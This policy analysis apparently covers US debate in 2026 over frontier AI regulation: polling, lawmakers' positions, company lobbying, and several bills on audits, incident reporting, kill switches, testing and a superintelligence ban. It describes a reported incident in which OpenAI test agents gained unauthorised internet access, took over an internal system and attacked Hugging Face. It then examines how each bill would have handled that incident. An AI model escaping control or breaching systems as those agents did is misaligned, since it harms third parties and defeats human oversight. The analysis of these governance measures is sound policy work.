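Survey questions that mention a tradeoff are more informative, because most people will support safety if they see no downside. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Because the question covered both safety and data security, though, some respondents may have cared more about their personal data than about a rogue model.

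CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet they preferred slowing AI down to leaving its pace alone, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Legislators can't easily slow AI down and still outpace China unless China slows down too. The poll is also awkward for Sanders because it offers little support for a permanent halt.

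The midterm elections don't strongly support either side. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes an exit poll in which over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, and most thought AI would do more harm than good. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said that post-election polling ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be true, since a voter may consider several factors major but decide on only one.

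Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but people objected to electricity bills and water use as well as to AI. Buchanan reports that respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. That suggests general support for regulation, though not for any particular safety test.

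The polls therefore give Congress good reason to take up the subject but don't show which rules it should choose. The consent argument doesn't settle that either, because an open vote in Congress to leave developers alone would satisfy it as well as a vote for strict rules. And even a popular American law wouldn't mean that people in other countries, who would share the danger, had consented.

### What Republican supporters argue

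Hawley argues for new rules whether or not the forecasts of extinction are accurate. On 30 September he said he didn't know if they were. He told a Senate hearing that AI agents are "a product" and that people who recklessly make one that crashes a hospital's emergency room should be responsible for the damage. He objected to "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

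Hawley would also make customers liable if they deploy agents recklessly, and let prosecutors charge a company that knows its agents can commit crimes but doesn't create reasonable safeguards. Sanders bases his case for a ban on experts' warnings that humans cannot control the technology. If those warnings turn out to be exaggerated, his case becomes much weaker, but Hawley's case for making companies pay does not.

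Hawley's emphasis on responsibility is also similar to the view of Sacks, who thinks liability already gives companies enough reason to be careful, but they disagree about whether existing law is clear enough. Liability would still be inadequate when a company can't pay for the harm it causes, which may be why Hawley also supports federal testing.

Some Republicans want a binding rule but don't want officials to carry it out. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that in September Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. Company control addresses the fear that officials could use the switch for censorship, but the switch doesn't help if the company wrongly believes its model is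 under control, as OpenAI did in early July.

Hawley and several Democrats dislike letting the companies write the rules. Hawley answered the companies' requests with "no, no, no", rejecting an antitrust exemption, industry-written regulations and further "colluding". Suspicion of the companies can unite people who disagree about almost everything else. For example, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September.

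### The companies that asked for rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, wanted them to be "capability-based", with a model's requirements depending on what it can do. OpenAI's proposals included testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Three days later Amodei made Anthropic's case for slowing down, and he too wanted regulation to cover every frontier company.

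Supporters of new rules can treat these requests as an admission, from the companies that know the models best, that voluntary measures aren't enough. Opponents see a plan to burden smaller competitors. Leading companies would ask for rules under either explanation. In the earlier example, a common rule raises each company's profit from 5 to 8, so even a selfish company caught in a wasteful race would want one. A company that hoped to keep out newcomers would want one too.

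The details of each company's request are more revealing. Independent tests and incident reports would expose the company to expense and embarrassment, while an antitrust waiver or a ban on state laws would free it from existing constraints. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, wrote in The Capitol Forum that immunity from existing law could be worth trillions of dollars to AI companies, and that they can control new regulatory systems far more easily than old ones.

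OpenAI's record in California is mixed. It opposed SB 1047 but later asked for a stronger SB 53. It also backed a California bill on independent auditors, but so late that doing so required little of the company. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that Lehane said on 9 September that OpenAI would support the bill, around the time Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced that he had signed it.

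OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman has also backed Leading the Future, a political network that announced about $100 million in funding in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, summarised the industry's message as a request for regulation that doesn't do "too much". That may be unfair to Anthropic, which has asked for rules that would slow its own work. But legislators can judge whether OpenAI's request for accident reports is useful, or Amodei's for an antitrust waiver is necessary, without settling either company's motives.

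### Audits, licences or a ban

| Main aim | Prominent supporters | What must be true for it to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans, audits and accident reports | Trahan and Jay Obernolte | Companies or officials act on what they learn |
| Enforceable federal standards | Cantwell and Mark Warner | Regulators can write standards that catch real dangers |
| Federal testing before release | Hawley and Blumenthal | Tests work, and the danger doesn't arise inside the company first |
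| A way to shut a model down | Lieu and Moran; Kennedy | Someone notices in time, and no copies have escaped |
| A pause or permanent ban | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | The US can enforce it, and foreign developers don't simply take over |

Officials can support several of these aims at once. Trahan calls her bill "just the start", and Warner tried in September to give a new federal board enforceable standards. They disagree most sharply over whether a company should need permission to proceed. Audits and reports leave that decision with the developer, while a testing requirement or a shutdown power can take it away. Taking it away protects the public more if officials judge well, but does more damage if they don't.

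Supporters of a pause think the milder measures would arrive too late. A new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a halt would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. But Congress would first have to pass a law to impose the halt, so its slowness is a problem for his plan too. An American halt also wouldn't stop developers abroad.

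They also disagree about how much power the states should keep. Trahan and Obernolte's bill would displace state laws on AI development for three years, which makes it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Cantwell opposes displacing state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Teachout wants enforcement to stay with many bodies so that an industry that captured the federal regulator would still face state attorneys general. Many state officials, including Bonta, also want Congress to act, but they don't want to give up the laws they are using now.

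These divisions matter because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If Democrats hold 56 seats and all vote together, they will need four Republicans. Senators like Hawley and Kennedy are the most likely to join them, but Hawley wants companies held liable for their mistakes, while Kennedy doesn't want the government to control AI systems.

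## What would the bills in Congress add?

The bills in Congress would give federal officials powers that existing law lacks or leaves unclear, including the power to stop a model inside the United States and the right to receive accident reports promptly. Their sponsors disagree about how far to trust developers and how much to leave to the states. In late November 2026, the two main House bills on dangerous AI models were still in committee, and individual senators had blocked two Senate bills in September.

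### Four designs

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put heavier duties on bigger developers. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, every company that trains a frontier model must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the department. A company counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had almost no revenue would not have the extra duties.

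A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. These federal verifiers would judge whether the company's plan is good enough, including for models it uses only internally, whereas Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan. The federal verifiers would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

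The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026) is narrower. It would require a company to be able to stop its system, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, could order the company to do so after an incident. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

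Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025) would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Developers would have to join a classified testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated could release a model that did badly. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

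Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, though accounts of it differ. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), written before the bill was introduced, describes a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. Crowell & Moring describe a ban on releasing superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The table's column on the bill is based on these two summaries, which don't cover every row.

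| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Companies earning at least $500 million from a costly system they offer to others | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue | Developers of superintelligence and, during the pause, of other advanced AI |
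| Testing | By the developer, with outside help | None required before release | By the Energy Department; developers must take part but needn't pass | Not described |
| Audits | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest, a review of adequacy at least every six months | Only to check that a company obeyed an order | Outside assessments "to the extent feasible" | Not described |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days | No separate duty | Not described |
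| Power to stop | Commerce can suspend development, internal use or release | DHS can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | No release without taking part | The ban and the pause |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day, and prison, for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for breaching an emergency order | At least $1 million a day | Not described |
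| State law | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No clause displacing state AI rules | No clause displacing state AI rules | Not described |

### A legal way to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That would fill the gap in export law, which can't stop American employees from training a model in Texas.

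If the act were in force and the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order would expire on 15 April unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Courts couldn't review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

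The secretary's power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. A secretary could argue that any model carrying such a risk today qualifies, even if nobody expects an accident soon.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to strike down an order that broke this rule. This might have helped Anthropic against the export letter in June. But officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign militaries.

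A verifier may also judge a model too dangerous even if it doesn't pose an imminent risk. The company then has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill would fine a company for not responding, but not expressly for responding without fixing the problem. It would require the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules would determine whether verifiers have any real authority.

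### Trahan's change from a ceiling to a floor

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking page. Crowell & Moring date it to June, probably confusing it with its parent, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. That draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

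The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. "New" could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones or only duties that states adopt later. But the sponsors' intention is plain enough, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

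Critics had attacked the June draft on this point. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Replacing three working state laws with a federal one is risky because a hostile administration could decline to enforce it.

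*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the sponsors' reply that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork. The sponsors also left the states more power than Haworth's phrase suggests. The July text keeps state laws that protect children and general laws that don't single out AI developers, so Bonta's consumer-law case against OpenAI could probably continue. State attorneys general could request the federal incident reports and sue for the federal fines. California would lose SB 53's main duties, but its attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

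On 19 November, Trahan's office described a revised bill that would preempt only weaker state laws "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Trahan hadn't published the bill's text by 26 November, and Obernolte hadn't endorsed the changes.

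The July text would bar states from requiring their own incident reports from developers. If a federal deadline of 72 hours were a floor instead, a state could keep a 24-hour deadline, but California's usual 15-day deadline would be replaced. Other provisions are harder to compare. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is more than the federal maximum for a one-day violation but less than the maximum for a four-day one. Unless the revised bill explains whether to compare whole laws or single clauses, judges will have to decide.

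A floor would also lack much of what the industry wanted from a federal law, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. The three current frontier laws differ little, though.

### The Hugging Face breach under each bill

The FRONTIER Act would have required the earliest warning. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt and even if it happens during a test. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI could have faced any of these deadlines:

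- About 29 May, if the clock started when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 8 July, if it started when the company found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.
- 22 July, if it started when OpenAI says it noticed the suspicious activity. By then the company had already made the breach public.

OpenAI would have argued for the last date, and might have succeeded because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". An earlier report would have given the commerce secretary a chance to intervene, and the emergency power covers unreleased models. But the secretary would have needed evidence of a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Officials who saw only unauthorised internet access in May would have struggled to show such a risk.

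The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a structured test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the prototype behind most of the attack was never on sale. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which Hugging Face's servers were not. Even if that argument succeeded, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, until 3 August.

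Lieu and Moran can't have written the bill with this breach in mind, because its text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The gap is still odd, because they introduced the bill two days after the disclosure and use the breach to promote it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also presents the attack as the bill's background. DHS could partly close the gap, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of the companies and systems covered. But only Congress could remove the exemption for tests, because the bill doesn't let DHS change the definition of an incident.

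Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, OpenAI would have had to take part in federal testing and supply information about the prototype on request. The Energy Department would test for scheming and loss of control, which might have revealed the danger. But the bill bans only the release of a model outside the developer's custody, and OpenAI hadn't released the prototype. OpenAI also wouldn't have had to tell the department when its agents escaped.

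The Sanders–Casar pause could have prevented the attack if it had started early enough to stop work on the prototype. It would also have stopped a great deal of harmless work.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would create rights to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. The bills could help a victim who can't prove that anyone intended the break-in, depending on what they require the victim to show. Under either bill, Hugging Face still wouldn't have known whose agents were inside its systems.

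### How large are the fines?

The Kill Switch Act's fines look less severe when compared with the revenue of the biggest developers. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The figure is unconfirmed, and it projects current sales over a year instead of adding up past ones. At that rate, a developer would take in about $192 million a day, while one with annual revenue of $500 million, the least that the Act covers, would take in about $1.4 million.

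| Maximum daily fine | At $70 billion a year | At $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation) | 0.5% of a day's revenue, or 7.5 minutes | 0.7 days' revenue |
| $2 million (Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation) | 1% of a day's revenue, or 15 minutes | 1.5 days' revenue |
| $10 million (FRONTIER Act, emergency order) | 5.2% of a day's revenue, or 75 minutes | 7.3 days' revenue |
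| $20 million (Kill Switch Act, emergency order) | 10.4% of a day's revenue, or 2.5 hours | 14.6 days' revenue |

Defying a DHS order for 25 days would cost the smaller company a year's revenue, but the larger one might profit from it. If the model brought in half of the larger company's revenue, the company would take in about $96 million a day by keeping it running and owe $20 million a day in fines. Running costs would reduce the gain, and a public fight with DHS would scare off some customers, but the fine alone might not make the company comply.

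At $2 million a day, a company that never built a working shutdown would owe $730 million after a year, about 1% of the larger developer's revenue. Congress could instead set fines as a share of revenue, as the European Union's AI Act does. A maximum of 3% of annual revenue, the EU's figure for developers of general-purpose models, would be $2.1 billion for the larger company and $15 million for the smaller one.

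Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. This is a stronger deterrent than the act's fines because executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The attorney general could also get a court order against a violation without proving irreparable harm. The Kill Switch Act would let DHS ask the attorney general to sue, but it has no criminal penalty of its own.

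### Objections and replies

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, made the main case against compulsory kill switches when he blocked a related bill by John Kennedy. He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the danger first. Kennedy replied that another study would only add delay.

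The revenue threshold in Lieu and Moran's bill excludes most prescription software, but the bill covers companies that run products built on frontier models, so a very successful medical product might qualify. Shutting it down without warning could hurt patients. The bill directs DHS to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving users to a backup, and to take account of any disruption to critical infrastructure. Lieu also argues that the danger already exists. He said closed models "are already doing" unauthorised hacks, in an interview his office reproduced in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

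Opponents of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill see it as indirect regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentator's blog, concedes that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal oversight of developers. But it calls the duty to supply information, with a fine for refusing, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new money. That could be a serious weakness, because an underfunded department might take months to test a model properly, while each refusal brings a developer a fine of at least $1 million a day.

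*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, presents the programme as a way to bring "real transparency". The bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence for later rules by Congress, and it has some protection against the growth that the blog predicts. The department must recommend a permanent system within 360 days, but only Congress could enact one, and changing the definition of the models covered would require a joint resolution. However, the recommendations may include nationalisation, which will not reassure people who already distrust the plan.

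Critics on the left dislike the FRONTIER Act's preemption, and its use of private verifiers is also open to question. A company would choose and presumably pay its verifier, as it does its auditor under the Accord. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules, and the department must revoke a verifier's licence if it misses dangers it should have found. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as almost the only thing keeping verifiers honest.

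The proposed ban raises the familiar problem of foreign competition, and it is also unclear which systems it would cover. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July, so the ban might already cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough. If a model had to meet every criterion, a very dangerous one might still be allowed. Sanders would rather stop too early because he doubts that humans could control a superintelligent system at all.

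### Other bills and where they stand

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Require a kill switch under company control | Paul blocked it on 16 September |
| Warner's review bill | Give a Commerce Department board enforceable standards | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Create a duty of care, allow officials to block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Talks stalled in late September |
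| Stop Rogue AI Act (Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler) | Have NIST write guidance on tracking and controlling agents | Announced on 9 September |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Obernolte) | Protect whistleblowers on AI | In committee since May 2025 |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Ro Khanna) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Planned |
| Lieu's second bill | Require testing, audits and disclosure, with a federal floor | In drafting |

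*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms of the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft. Everett reported on 29 September that senators might fail to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

The objections by Paul and Cruz don't show how many senators oppose the bills. Kennedy had used unanimous consent, a fast procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote unless someone objects, so one senator can block a bill that the other 99 support. Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Two of his less controversial bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

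### The lame-duck session and the new Congress

Republicans control both chambers until 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan's revision makes that timetable look doubtful. Her party will soon control the agenda, so she has little reason to rush through a version that many Democrats dislike.

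Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu still wants his bill passed in December and said it "can be done in a lame duck session". Export restrictions on AI chips have better prospects. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both want them in the annual defence bill. The restrictions could slow Chinese developers but would place no safety requirements on American ones.

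In January Democrats take over both chambers, and Lieu will join the House leadership as caucus chair. Democrats will still disagree among themselves, partly over which committees should handle AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act falls mainly under the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Kill Switch Act under Homeland Security. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel that would take work away from them.

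Trump is a bigger obstacle. Even if all 259 House Democrats and 56 Democratic senators voted to override a veto, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In the lame-duck session, he could also block a bill by leaving it unsigned if Congress adjourns before he has had ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider it.

Trahan's revision may have made a veto more likely. Trump has demanded a single federal standard since 2025, and the July text offered him one for frontier safety in return for new duties on developers. A federal floor takes away most of that offer because states could still set stricter rules. But a ceiling could lose Democratic votes that the bill needs to reach him. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that displacing state laws would take bipartisan compromise even with all three branches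 of government involved. The election has since given Democrats less reason to concede.

A bill that only required incident reports might avoid this bargain. Clayton has said the government should consider requiring these reports, and Trump could present a reporting law as support for his own task force. Congress could also attach the reporting requirement to a defence or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto. Neither route would give officials the power to stop a model, the part of the FRONTIER Act that Trump's allies are most likely to resist.
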